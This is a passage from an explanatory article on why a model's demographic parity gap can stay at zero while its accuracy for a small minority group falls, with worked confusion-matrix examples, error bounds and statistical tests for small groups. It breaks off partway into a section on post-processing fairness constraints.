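# Demographic parity and accuracy differences: how to tell whether a model has got worse for a minority group

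## Selection rates, accuracy and the example used throughout

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for machine-learning models that make decisions about people. A model satisfies it when the same share of every group gets a favourable answer. For example, if 40% of the men who apply are accepted, 40% of the women who apply must be accepted too. The demographic parity gap is the difference between those shares. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right, and analysts can calculate it separately for each group.

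The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. This matters most when someone changes a model already in use, perhaps by retraining it or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware, and must judge whether the change has hurt one group of people. The judgement is hardest when that group makes up a small part of the data.

### Testing a classifier group by group

The models here are binary classifiers, programs that take in facts about a case and return yes or no. Suppose a college uses one to predict which applicants would pass a demanding course. It gives a place to each applicant who gets a yes, called a positive prediction. An applicant's true label is positive if they would actually pass and negative if they would not.

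To test the classifier, the college needs people whose results it already knows, such as former students who all took the course. It runs the classifier on their old application forms and compares the predictions with what happened. There are four possible outcomes:

- true positive (TP): the classifier predicted a pass, and the student passed;
- false positive (FP): the classifier predicted a pass, and the student failed;
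- false negative (FN): the classifier predicted a fail, and the student passed;
- true negative (TN): the classifier predicted a fail, and the student failed.

The table of these four counts is called a "confusion matrix" because it shows whether the classifier is confusing one class with another, as the online textbook chapter *Model Evaluation* explains. Testing by group means filling in one table for each group. Here, "minority" means the smaller group in the data and "majority" the larger one, whatever their standing in society.

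A false negative denies a capable applicant a place, while a false positive admits someone who will fail the course. Each error can have a different effect in other tasks. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that when a lender predicts default, "positive" usually means the bad outcome, and that this is a frequent source of confusion.

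The college also can't skip the test by deleting group membership from the application forms. *Classification* shows that a classifier can often predict a person's group fairly accurately from other features, even if each is only slightly correlated with the group, as long as there are enough of them.

### Measures of who gets a yes

Write n for the number of people in a group, so that n = TP + FP + FN + TN. Two rates then describe the group:

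- selection rate = (TP + FP) / n, the share who receive a positive prediction;
- base rate = (TP + FN) / n, the share whose true label is positive.

Changing the model can change the selection rate but not the base rate, which depends only on the test data.

The demographic parity gap compares selection rates. For two groups, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it as the absolute difference:

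- demographic parity gap = | selection rate of A − selection rate of B |

With more than two groups, people usually subtract the lowest selection rate from the highest. The open-source Python library Fairlearn does this, according to its *Common fairness metrics*. It also offers a ratio, the lowest rate divided by the highest. Perfect parity gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

The choice between difference and ratio can matter a good deal. The online chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a classifier on invented hiring data and finds selection rates of 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 0.12, which sounds modest, but the ratio is 0.48, meaning that non-binary applicants are selected less than half as often as men. Researchers often treat a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, a convention that *When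 Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) follows while noting that it is not legally binding. The hiring model narrowly misses this threshold. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes an alternative that averages the difference over all pairs of groups. By that measure the hiring model's figure is 0.08, which is below the threshold.

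Demographic parity is popular partly because it is so simple. *Classification* adds that it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically, which endears it to researchers. It also needs no true labels, a point that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) makes explicit. The college could work out its parity gap on the day it sends out offers. To work out accuracy it would have to wait for exam results, and even then it would learn nothing about the applicants it turned away. (Where the labels themselves reflect past bias, doing without them can be an advantage in its own right.)

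Demographic parity also resembles the "four-fifths rule" in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. This is in effect the parity ratio with a threshold of 0.8.

Despite this resemblance, *Group Fairness Metrics* cautions that meeting the metric does not imply compliance with the law, and Fairlearn holds that the four-fifths rule has no validity outside US federal employment law. The rule's standing within that law is now also in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that the guidelines, though still in effect, are unconstitutional because they provide for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's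 likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines.

Two groups can have equal selection rates even when qualified applicants in one group are less likely to be selected. In an example from Google's *Fairness*, a teaching page on machine learning, a university admits 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants, so both groups have a selection rate of 20% and the parity gap is zero. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants are qualified. Everyone admitted is qualified, so a qualified majority applicant has a 46% chance of getting in and a qualified minority applicant has a 27% chance.

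### Measures of who gets the right answer

Accuracy brings the true labels in:

- group accuracy = (TP + TN) / n
- accuracy difference = accuracy of A − accuracy of B, for one model
- accuracy drop = accuracy under the original model − accuracy under the changed model, for one group

A model has accuracy parity when the accuracy difference is zero. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes this as equal overall correctness, regardless of the type of error. Some works, such as the survey *Who is Responsible?* (2025), take the absolute value of the difference, so readers also need each group's accuracy to know which group is worse off.

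The accuracy difference, which compares two groups under the same model, is easy to confuse with the accuracy drop, which is how much accuracy one group loses when the model changes. If a change lowered both groups' accuracy by ten points, each group would have a drop of ten points, but the difference between them would not change.

A group's errors are either false positives or false negatives. The false positive share is FP / n and the false negative share is FN / n, so group accuracy equals 1 minus the sum of the two shares.

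Overall accuracy is accuracy on everyone together. It equals the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size:

- overall accuracy = (share of people in A × accuracy of A) + (share of people in B × accuracy of B)

The last measure, the equalized odds gap, needs two further rates, and these have different denominators from the shares above. The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the fraction of people with a positive label who get a yes. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the fraction of people with a negative label who get one. A model satisfies equalized odds when both rates are the same in every group. To get a single number, Fairlearn takes the between-group difference in each rate and reports the larger:

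- equalized odds gap = the larger of | TPR of A − TPR of B | and | FPR of A − FPR of B |

### The original model and the changed model

Suppose the college has 10,000 former students to test on, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In both groups 40% passed the course, which is 3,600 people in A and 400 in B. The original model has a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in each group.

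**Original model**

| Group | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,060 | 540 | 540 | 4,860 | 9,000 |
| B | 340 | 60 | 60 | 540 | 1,000 |

The model selects 3,060 + 540 = 3,600 people in A and 340 + 60 = 400 in B, which is 40% of each group. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives an identity for the selection rate: base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. For both groups, this is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.40. Accuracy is also the same in both groups, at 88% (7,920 / 9,000 in A and 880 / 1,000 in B).

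Now the college replaces this model with a modified version, and only group B's counts change.

**Changed model**

| Group | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,060 | 540 | 540 | 4,860 | 9,000 |
| B | 220 | 180 | 180 | 420 | 1,000 |

In group B, the changed model selects 220 + 180 = 400 people, the same number as the original model. It classifies 220 + 420 = 640 people in the group correctly, compared with 880 for the original model. The measures are as follows.

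| Measure | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 40% | 40% |
| Selection rate, B | 40% | 40% |
| Demographic parity gap (difference) | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Group accuracy, A | 88% | 88% |
| Group accuracy, B | 88% | 64% |
| Accuracy difference, A − B | 0 | 24 points |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 85.6% |
| False positive share, B | 6% | 18% |
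| False negative share, B | 6% | 18% |
| True positive rate, B | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate, B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0.30 |

Group B's accuracy fell by 24 points, while group A's did not change. The accuracy difference between the groups is also 24 points in this example because they started with equal accuracy. The equalized odds gap is 0.30, the larger of the differences in true positive rate (0.85 against 0.55, a difference of 0.30) and false positive rate (0.10 against 0.30, a difference of 0.20).

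For group B, the number of wrong answers triples, from 120 to 360 in a thousand, but overall accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, from 88% to 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 64% = 85.6%. The new model also has perfect demographic parity, so it meets both the 0.1 convention and the four-fifths threshold. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy and the parity gap might well approve the change.

Even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity when the groups' base rates differ, as in Google's admissions case, where 44% of majority applicants and 75% of minority applicants were qualified. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a model satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 31 percentage points in the admissions case. In the college's data the base rates are equal, so parity alone forces no errors in either group, and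 equal selection does not require group B's losses.

How, then, can a model make 240 more mistakes about a thousand people and still say yes to exactly 400 of them?

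## Why the parity gap can stay at zero while a group loses accuracy

The changed model turns down 120 more of the group B students who would pass and accepts 120 more of those who would fail. Both changes are mistakes, but the total number of group B students accepted stays the same.

### Net error and total error

The same counting works for any group and any classifier. Start with everyone in the group whose true label is positive. Take away the false negatives, whom the classifier misses, and the true positives are left. Add the false positives, and the result is everyone the classifier selects:

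- number selected = number with a positive label − FN + FP

Dividing by the size of the group gives an identity for the selection rate. The error rate, which is 1 minus the group's accuracy, uses the same two shares:

- selection rate = base rate + false positive share − false negative share
- error rate = false positive share + false negative share

A group's selection rate equals its base rate plus its false positives minus its false negatives, with both counted as shares of the whole group. Its error rate is the sum of those two shares. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups' selection rates, so a group's mistakes affect it only to the extent that one kind outnumbers the other.

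For group B, the original model's selection rate is 40% + 6% − 6% = 40%, and its error rate is 6% + 6% = 12%. The changed model's selection rate is 40% + 18% − 18%, which is still 40%, and its error rate is 36%.

If the college tests both models on the same people, the base rate drops out of the comparison:

- change in selection rate = rise in false positive share − rise in false negative share
- accuracy drop = rise in false positive share + rise in false negative share

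The same accuracy drop can therefore come with very different parity gaps. Each row below adds 240 mistakes on group B to the original model's results and leaves group A's results unchanged.

| New false negatives, B | New false positives, B | Selection rate, B | Demographic parity gap | Group accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 16% | 24 points | 64% |
| 180 | 60 | 28% | 12 points | 64% |
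| 120 | 120 | 40% | 0 | 64% |
| 0 | 240 | 64% | 24 points | 64% |

(The opposite can happen too: if new errors of one kind replace old errors of the other, the gap moves and accuracy doesn't.)

Accuracy far below 64% is possible with a zero parity gap. If group B's base rate and selection rate are both 40%, the 400 people the model selects could be exactly the 400 who would pass, or 400 who would all fail. Group B's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 100% down to 20% while the parity gap stays at zero.

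If nobody controls a group's selection rate, it would be a coincidence for the two kinds of error to cancel exactly, but people who care about parity often do control it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives an example with credit scores, in which each racial group has a separate cut-off so that the same fraction of every group qualifies for a loan. Once a group's selection rate is fixed, if the scores get worse and the model misses one more qualified person, it must also accept one more unqualified person to keep the total the same. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list this trade of false negatives for false positives among the criterion's drawbacks. The parity gap is therefore least informative about accuracy when someone has tuned the model to make the gap small.

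### Careful selection in one group, careless in the other

The identity shows how the errors cancel. A model can start making them in just one group if, for example, it selects well among the majority but more or less at random among the minority.

The changed model's results fit this description. Suppose the college had kept the original model for a random third of group B and drawn lots for the other two thirds, giving each person a 40% chance of a place. On average, it would have had 220 true positives and 180 false positives, the same counts as the changed model. If it had drawn lots for the whole group, accuracy would have been 52%, and the parity gap would still have been about zero.

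This objection to demographic parity is old. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a decision maker who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against choosing from that group again, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also report a milder version that apparently occurs in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms comply but take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates.

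At the college, 85% of the group A students whom the changed model admits go on to pass (3,060 of 3,600), compared with only 55% in group B (220 of 400). A lecturer who saw these results a year later might well conclude that group B's applicants are weaker, although 40% of applicants in each group would have passed. The textbook chapter *Classification* makes the same point with a company that hires diligently from one group and carelessly from another. It compares this to the "glass cliff", where firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executive when the firm is already struggling, and then to replace them with White men when it does badly.

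This can happen without anyone intending it. Dwork and colleagues imagine two cultures. The first steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, and the second does the reverse. An organisation that knows only the second culture looks for talented people by selecting those who studied economics. It can select equal shares from both groups and still choose the less talented people from the first, because it ignores group membership. A classifier trained mostly on majority data can make the same mistake if a feature that indicates ability in the majority indicates something else in the minority.

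Hardt and colleagues likewise say that careless selection can arise naturally when there is little or no training data for a group. But *Classification* notes that if the two groups were alike in every way relevant to the task, extra data about one would help the model with both. A shortage of minority data is harmful when the groups differ in how their features relate to the outcome.

Hardt and colleagues found a real difference of this kind in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. The scores separated good borrowers from bad ones better among white people, the majority, than among Black, Hispanic or Asian people. A lender who set cut-offs to accept the same share of each group would have better information for choosing among white applicants than among the others, but the selection rates would not show this. Parity would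 also give the lender little reason to improve, since a lottery among minority applicants would satisfy it equally well.

That also makes demographic parity easy to abuse. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, people can game several fairness measures, and this one particularly easily. The survey does defend parity for cases where the labels themselves are flawed or biased. The careless-selection objection is limited in those cases, because it depends on knowing who was really qualified. If the course's examiners had marked group B unfairly, some of the changed model's "false positives" might be capable students whom the examiners failed. The college's example assumes the labels are correct, but in a real case somebody has to check them.

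### One answer for everybody

A model can also reach perfect parity without predicting anything, by making the same decision for every applicant. Both groups have a selection rate of 100% if it accepts everyone and 0% if it rejects everyone.

At the college, a model that always predicted "no" would be correct for 60% of each group, because 60% of each group would fail. Accuracy would drop by 28 points in both groups, but the parity gap and the accuracy difference would be zero. The equalized odds gap, which clearly flagged the changed model, would also be zero, because the true and false positive rates would be 0 in each group. Comparing the groups would therefore not reveal that the model had stopped working.

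The changed model's 64% accuracy for group B means it gets only 40 more people in a thousand right than refusing everyone, which would be 60% accurate. When one outcome is rare, giving everyone the same answer can be very accurate. *Classification* gives the example of a classifier that predicts that nobody will die in a traffic accident next year. It is almost always right about any given person, but it has no value for assessing risk.

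*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023) reports something close to this collapse in a real model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked to classify loan applicants from the German Credit dataset as good or bad credit risks, without seeing any examples first. It put almost everyone in the "good" class. As a result, the differences between subgroups in selection rate and true positive rate were both near zero, while accuracy in each subgroup was near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. On an income dataset, the same model's true positive rates for men and women differed by as much as 0.483. Someone who compared only these differences would think the German Credit predictions were much fairer.

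Requiring parity can itself push a model towards treating everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender that wants to show the better of two loan advertisements to people with good credit. A minority makes up a tenth of the population, and nearly all of its members have low credit scores. The lender must give the minority the same chance of seeing the better advertisement as everyone else, and must also treat people with similar credit alike. Parity requires it to treat the low-scoring minority like the high-scoring majority. It must then treat low-scoring members of the majority the same way, because their credit is similar to the minority's. The lender can now only show everyone the same advertisement or pick one at random with the same odds for all. Both policies are fair in a sense, but neither uses credit scores.

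Without the similarity rule, a lender could treat similar people differently and reach parity in other ways, including the careless selection described above.

### What parity costs when base rates differ

When base rates differ, parity forces some errors, as Zhao and Gordon's result for exact parity showed. They also prove a more general version, which covers models that come close to parity without reaching it:

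- error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ difference in base rates − demographic parity gap

Zhao and Gordon's proof uses a measure of distance between probability distributions, but for yes-or-no predictions it comes down to three steps.

1. In each group, the distance between the selection rate and the base rate is the size of the net error. Net error can't be larger than total error, so this distance is at most the group's error rate.
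2. Picture the rates as points on a line, and travel from A's base rate to A's selection rate, then to B's selection rate, then to B's base rate. This route is at least as long as the direct distance between the two base rates.
3. By step 1, the first leg is at most A's error rate and the last leg is at most B's. The middle leg is the parity gap. So the difference in base rates is at most the two error rates plus the parity gap, and subtracting the gap from both sides gives the bound.

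If the gap is zero, it follows that at least one group's error rate is half the base-rate difference or more.

No tighter general bound is possible, because some models meet this one exactly. In Zhao and Gordon's example, everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a negative one. A model that predicts a positive label for everyone has error rates of 0 and 1, which add up to the base-rate difference of 1. Most models have a total error above the bound. In Google's admissions example, the bound is 31 points, but the university rejects so many qualified people that the error rates are 24% for the majority and 55% for the minority, a total of 79 points.

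The bound is the same whichever group bears the errors. Suppose that Google's university could tell exactly who was qualified, had to select equal shares of both groups, and wanted to make as few mistakes as possible. It could raise the majority's selection rate to 75%, the minority's base rate, by admitting 25 unqualified majority applicants. Or it could lower the minority's selection rate to 44%, the majority's base rate, by rejecting about six qualified minority applicants. It would choose the second option because that makes fewer mistakes. The minority's error rate would then be 31% and the majority's zero, with an overall error rate of about 6%. Zhao and Gordon warn that, although their bound treats the groups equally whatever their size, overall error can stay small even when the minority's error is large.

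Demographic parity can also make it harder for qualified people outside the minority group to be accepted. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, a single cut-off for all races made it significantly harder for Black borrowers who would repay to qualify than for others who would repay. Under demographic parity, it was easier for these Black borrowers than for the others. If loans were profitable only to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, parity left the lender with 69.8% of the maximum profit. A rule that equalised only the true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, left 92.8%.

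Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, look for a way out by aiming for equalized odds instead of parity. The identity for the selection rate from the first section, base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, shows what this does to the gap. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves:

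- demographic parity gap = difference in base rates × | true positive rate − false positive rate |

The gap can then be anything up to the difference in base rates. A perfect classifier, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, has a gap equal to that difference. The lower bound on error then falls to zero, so both groups can have low error rates, though this isn't guaranteed. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a dataset with unbalanced groups, only their method equalised the groups' error rates, and it reduced overall performance.

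The same formula shows that when base rates are unequal, a model can meet both criteria only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Such a model is as likely to give a yes to someone who will fail as to someone who will pass, so its answers don't help predict who will pass. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for scores as well as for yes-or-no answers. It also proves that passing any finite checklist of such criteria can't certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ at all, the model violates some further criterion. The paper's definition of a criterion includes differences that may harm nobody, so the theorem is better read as a warning against certificates than as proof that every model is unjust.

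### The Adult income experiment

Zhao and Gordon also tested the effect of pushing a model towards parity. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rate was 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and men made up about two thirds of the data.

To reduce the parity gap, they trained a second network, called an adversary, to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of them. They trained the first network both to predict income well and to make the adversary fail. If the representation contains no information about sex, predictions based on it can't depend on sex either. A setting called the debiasing strength controlled the weight given to the second goal.

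Zhao and Gordon report the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them. The higher rate is half of (sum + difference), and the lower is half of (sum − difference). The overall error rate can be used to work out which group had the higher rate. Without debiasing, the overall rate was 0.157, which, with twice as many men as women, is possible only if men had the higher rate. The last two columns below give the separate rates calculated this way, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

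| Debiasing strength | Demographic parity gap | Sum of error rates | Difference in error rates | Error rate, men | Error rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 19.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 19.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The strongest debiasing cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028 but made the model less accurate for both sexes. Men's error rate rose by about 4.1 percentage points and women's by about 4.4. Women's error rate had been so low that this increased it by more than half, to 12.4%. Predicting a low income for every woman would have produced a lower error rate of 11.3%, the share of women with high incomes.

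The last increase in strength, from 5 to 50, caused most of the loss in accuracy. The error rate rose by about three points for women and three and a half for men, while the parity gap narrowed by only 0.004. Someone choosing between these two settings by the parity gap alone would have picked the less accurate model.

The bound does not explain all the extra errors. At the strongest setting, it requires the error rates to add up to at least 0.197 − 0.028 = 0.169, and the original model's total was already 0.275, so a model with the smaller gap and no extra errors would also have satisfied it. Zhao and Gordon's results are consistent with their theory, as they say, but the extra errors probably come more from the method, which seems to have removed information about income along with information about sex.

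The difference in error rates barely moved, from 0.115 to 0.112. Zhao and Gordon had shown that removing group information can bring two groups' error rates together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar for both groups. They attribute the small change here to noise in the data and to differences between the best rules for men and women.

The accuracy difference narrowed slightly here while women's errors rose by half, even though it is supposed to catch what the parity gap misses. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's removes any loss that the two groups share, just as subtracting false negatives from false positives removes errors that cancel. To find such a loss, an evaluator needs each group's accuracy under each model (four numbers in this case), not just the differences.

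## Is the change in the gap larger than small-group noise?

The changed model left group B's selection rate at exactly 40%. In practice, changing a model usually moves the parity gap a little, and someone has to decide whether the movement is more than chance. When a group is small, chance alone can move the gap a lot.

Part of the reason is that each decision moves the selection rate more in a smaller group. In a group of 1,000 people, one changed decision moves the rate by 0.1 percentage points. In a group of 50, it moves the rate by 2 points, so five changed decisions can take a gap from zero to the 0.1 convention (10 points). In a group of one, the selection rate can only be 0% or 100%.

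The test data usually stand in for future applicants. Another 50 former students would have produced a somewhat different selection rate under the same model, and this variation from sample to sample is the noise. If the college cared only about the original 50, there would be nothing to estimate, because the change would just be that five of them got a different answer.

### How precise a selection rate is

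The standard error of a selection rate is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the rate the model would show over the whole population that the sample represents. For a selection rate r in a group of n people:

- standard error = √( r × (1 − r) / n )

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If the college drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

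For group B, with 1,000 members and a selection rate of 40%, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, and the margin on either side is about 3 points. With 50 members, the standard error is 6.9 points and the margin is about 14, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%.

The parity gap depends on two selection rates, and both contribute noise:

- standard error of the gap = √( standard error of A² + standard error of B² )

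*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the difference between the two rates follows a normal distribution in large samples, with this standard error. Group A has 9,000 members, so the standard error of its rate is only 0.5 points. If group B has 50 members, the margin on the gap is still about 14 points, and more data on group A would hardly reduce it. A model whose true selection rate was 40% for both groups would show a gap of more than 10 points in roughly 15% of such samples.

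Noise can even make the wrong group appear disadvantaged. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia. When the true gap was 7 points to the disadvantage of Black people, White people appeared to be the disadvantaged group in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and in 25% of samples of 500. By the formula above, sampling alone should cause this mistake in only about 1% and 5% of samples, respectively. The simulation also retrained the model on 100 different splits of the data and resampled each audit set, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Real audits have extra sources of noise too, so the formula's result is best treated as a minimum.

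### Comparing two models on the same people

The college tests both models on the same former students, and this makes the comparison much more precise. Most people get the same answer from both models, so only the flips matter. An upward flip changes a no to a yes, and a downward flip changes a yes to a no. For one group:

- change in selection rate = (upward flips − downward flips) / n
- standard error of the change = √( upward flips + downward flips − (upward flips − downward flips)² / n ) / n

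The second formula comes from scoring each person +1 for an upward flip, −1 for a downward flip and 0 for no change. The change in selection rate is the average score, and the formula is the usual standard error of an average.

Suppose a retrained model changes 30 of group B's 1,000 decisions, 5 from reject to accept and 25 from accept to reject. The selection rate falls by 2 points, with a standard error of √(30 − 400/1,000) / 1,000, or 0.54 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from −3.1 to −0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the college had treated the paired results as two separate samples, the margin of error would have been 4.3 points, too wide to distinguish the fall from noise.

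To test a change in the gap, the college would subtract group A's change from group B's and combine the two standard errors as before. It should keep the sign of the gap, because if group B's selection rate goes from 3 points below group A's to 3 points above, the absolute gap stays at 3 points even though the signed gap has changed by 6.

The changed model flipped at least 240 of group B's decisions, 120 in each direction. The change in selection rate is zero, with a margin of 3 points. A larger sample would shrink the margin, but the estimate would stay at zero because the flips cancel. We can tell from the flip counts that about a quarter of the group got a different decision, but we need the true labels to tell which decisions were right.

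With few flips, the normal approximation behind these intervals is too confident. McNemar's test, in its exact form, treats each flip as a coin toss that is equally likely to come up "upward" or "downward" if the change has no overall tendency. Five flips that all go downward have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which misses the usual 5% cut-off. Six have a probability of 3.1%. So the selection rate must change by at least six people, on balance, before this test can find a significant difference. In a group of 1,000 that is 0.6 points. In a group of 50 it is 12 points, which is more than the whole of the 0.1 convention. (The standard-error formula would have put five downward flips in a group of 50 at −10 points with a margin of 8.3, and wrongly suggested that they were significant.)

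Flips rarely all go the same way, and a test needs more of them to detect a tendency when the split is more even. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models on matched pairs, gives figures for McNemar's test. With nine differing pairs, about 91% must go the same way for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the tendency. A three-to-one split requires about 30 differing pairs. In a group of 50, the model would have to change its answer for 60% of the members to produce that many. The protocol reports any slice of the data with fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample" and does not test it.

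Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, show how easily such a change can pass for an improvement. They had a language model classify 20,000 Californian census records by employment status, first with 32-bit arithmetic and then with the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that companies use to save computing power. The parity gap between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, so the model went from failing their 0.05 tolerance to passing it.

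The 8-bit version also selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the original, it failed again. When they weighted the records to represent the population, the interval for the change in the gap included zero. They conclude that their results do not show that the 8-bit version is fairer.

In tests of a smaller language model and some simpler classifiers, lowering the precision changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. Counting each lower-precision version separately, there were nine changes, but the confidence interval for the before-and-after difference excluded zero in only two. If the original model's interval contains the pass mark, a later switch from fail to pass is weak evidence of a real change.

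### Why gaps across many groups are too large

Noise is as likely to raise group B's measured selection rate as to lower it, but the parity gap can't be negative. If two groups have identical true rates, chance will push one measured rate above the other, and the gap will be positive whichever rate is higher. With 9,000 people in group A, 50 in group B and no true gap, the average measured gap would be about 5.5 points.

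The problem gets worse with more groups, because the gap is then the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which chance is most likely to have exaggerated. Combining attributes such as race, sex and age creates more groups and makes them smaller. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this as both a moral and a statistical problem, and proposes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests instead of raw estimates.

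Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the highest-minus-lowest gap that Fairlearn uses. All six come out too high on average. For summaries based on absolute differences, the proof rests on Jensen's inequality. Positive and negative errors cancel when one averages the differences themselves, but they can't cancel once each has lost its sign. For the variance between groups, the excess has an exact formula:

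- expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

Lum and colleagues used simulations to study other summaries, such as the highest group result minus the lowest, because these were harder to analyse mathematically. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, gave each group a true performance level, and generated 1,000 sets of results for each arrangement. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model was less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups, even if the true variation was the same.

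In a further simulation, 100 groups of 50 people all had the same true performance, 80%. The true variance between groups was zero, but the formula gives an expected measured variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of this excess corrects the measured variance.

Without a further correction, the bootstrap gives badly wrong intervals for such a summary. It draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time, which adds noise to the noise already in the data. In the simulation where all groups performed equally, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the true value of zero, even after the correction. Once Lum and colleagues corrected for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

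They then trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age bands, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test set. Uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The smallest groups held too few people to determine whether the model treated the groups equally.

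Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found a related mistake in an early draft of their paper *AgentFairBench*, which tests whether language models make different hiring, lending and medical decisions about the same person when only the name changes. Each profile comes in six versions, with names that suggest different combinations of race and gender. To measure noise, they submitted identical profiles more than once. The draft divided the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs of the same version. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity.

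But six random draws spread out more than two do. Morla and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed and the name has no effect, the expected ratio is 2.25. The table gives their factors for other numbers of groups. The last column applies the same mathematics to the parity gap when every group has 50 people and a true selection rate of 40%.

| Number of groups | Expected spread, relative to two groups | Expected parity gap with no true difference |
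|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 8 points |
| 3 | 1.50 | 12 points |
| 4 | 1.82 | 14 points |
| 6 | 2.25 | 18 points |
| 10 | 2.73 | 21 points |

A model that treated six such groups identically would usually fail the 0.1 convention.

An evaluator can account for noise by comparing the measured gap with the gap that noise alone would produce across the same number of groups. One way is to shuffle the group labels at random many times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and count how often the shuffled data give a gap at least as large as the real one. Morla and colleagues shuffle the names within each set of six and prove that this test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level.

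Their corrected results show that a wide spread and a consistent effect can each occur without the other. In two of the combinations of model and task they tested, the scores spread more widely than noise could explain, but no group came out consistently ahead. In four hiring combinations, the spread was not unusually wide, but names suggesting white men were at a small, consistent disadvantage, which a check on the spread alone would have missed.

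### A gap set by eight defendants

The 2026 study *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows how very small groups can affect a before-and-after comparison. It tests ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that leaves a trained model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off, chosen here to bring the groups' selection rates together. Its eight evaluations cover criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, farm loans, a benchmark collection, health care and school performance. Two of them use the same data, so there are seven independent sources. Each evaluation uses two or three types of model, which gives 21 combinations of model and dataset.

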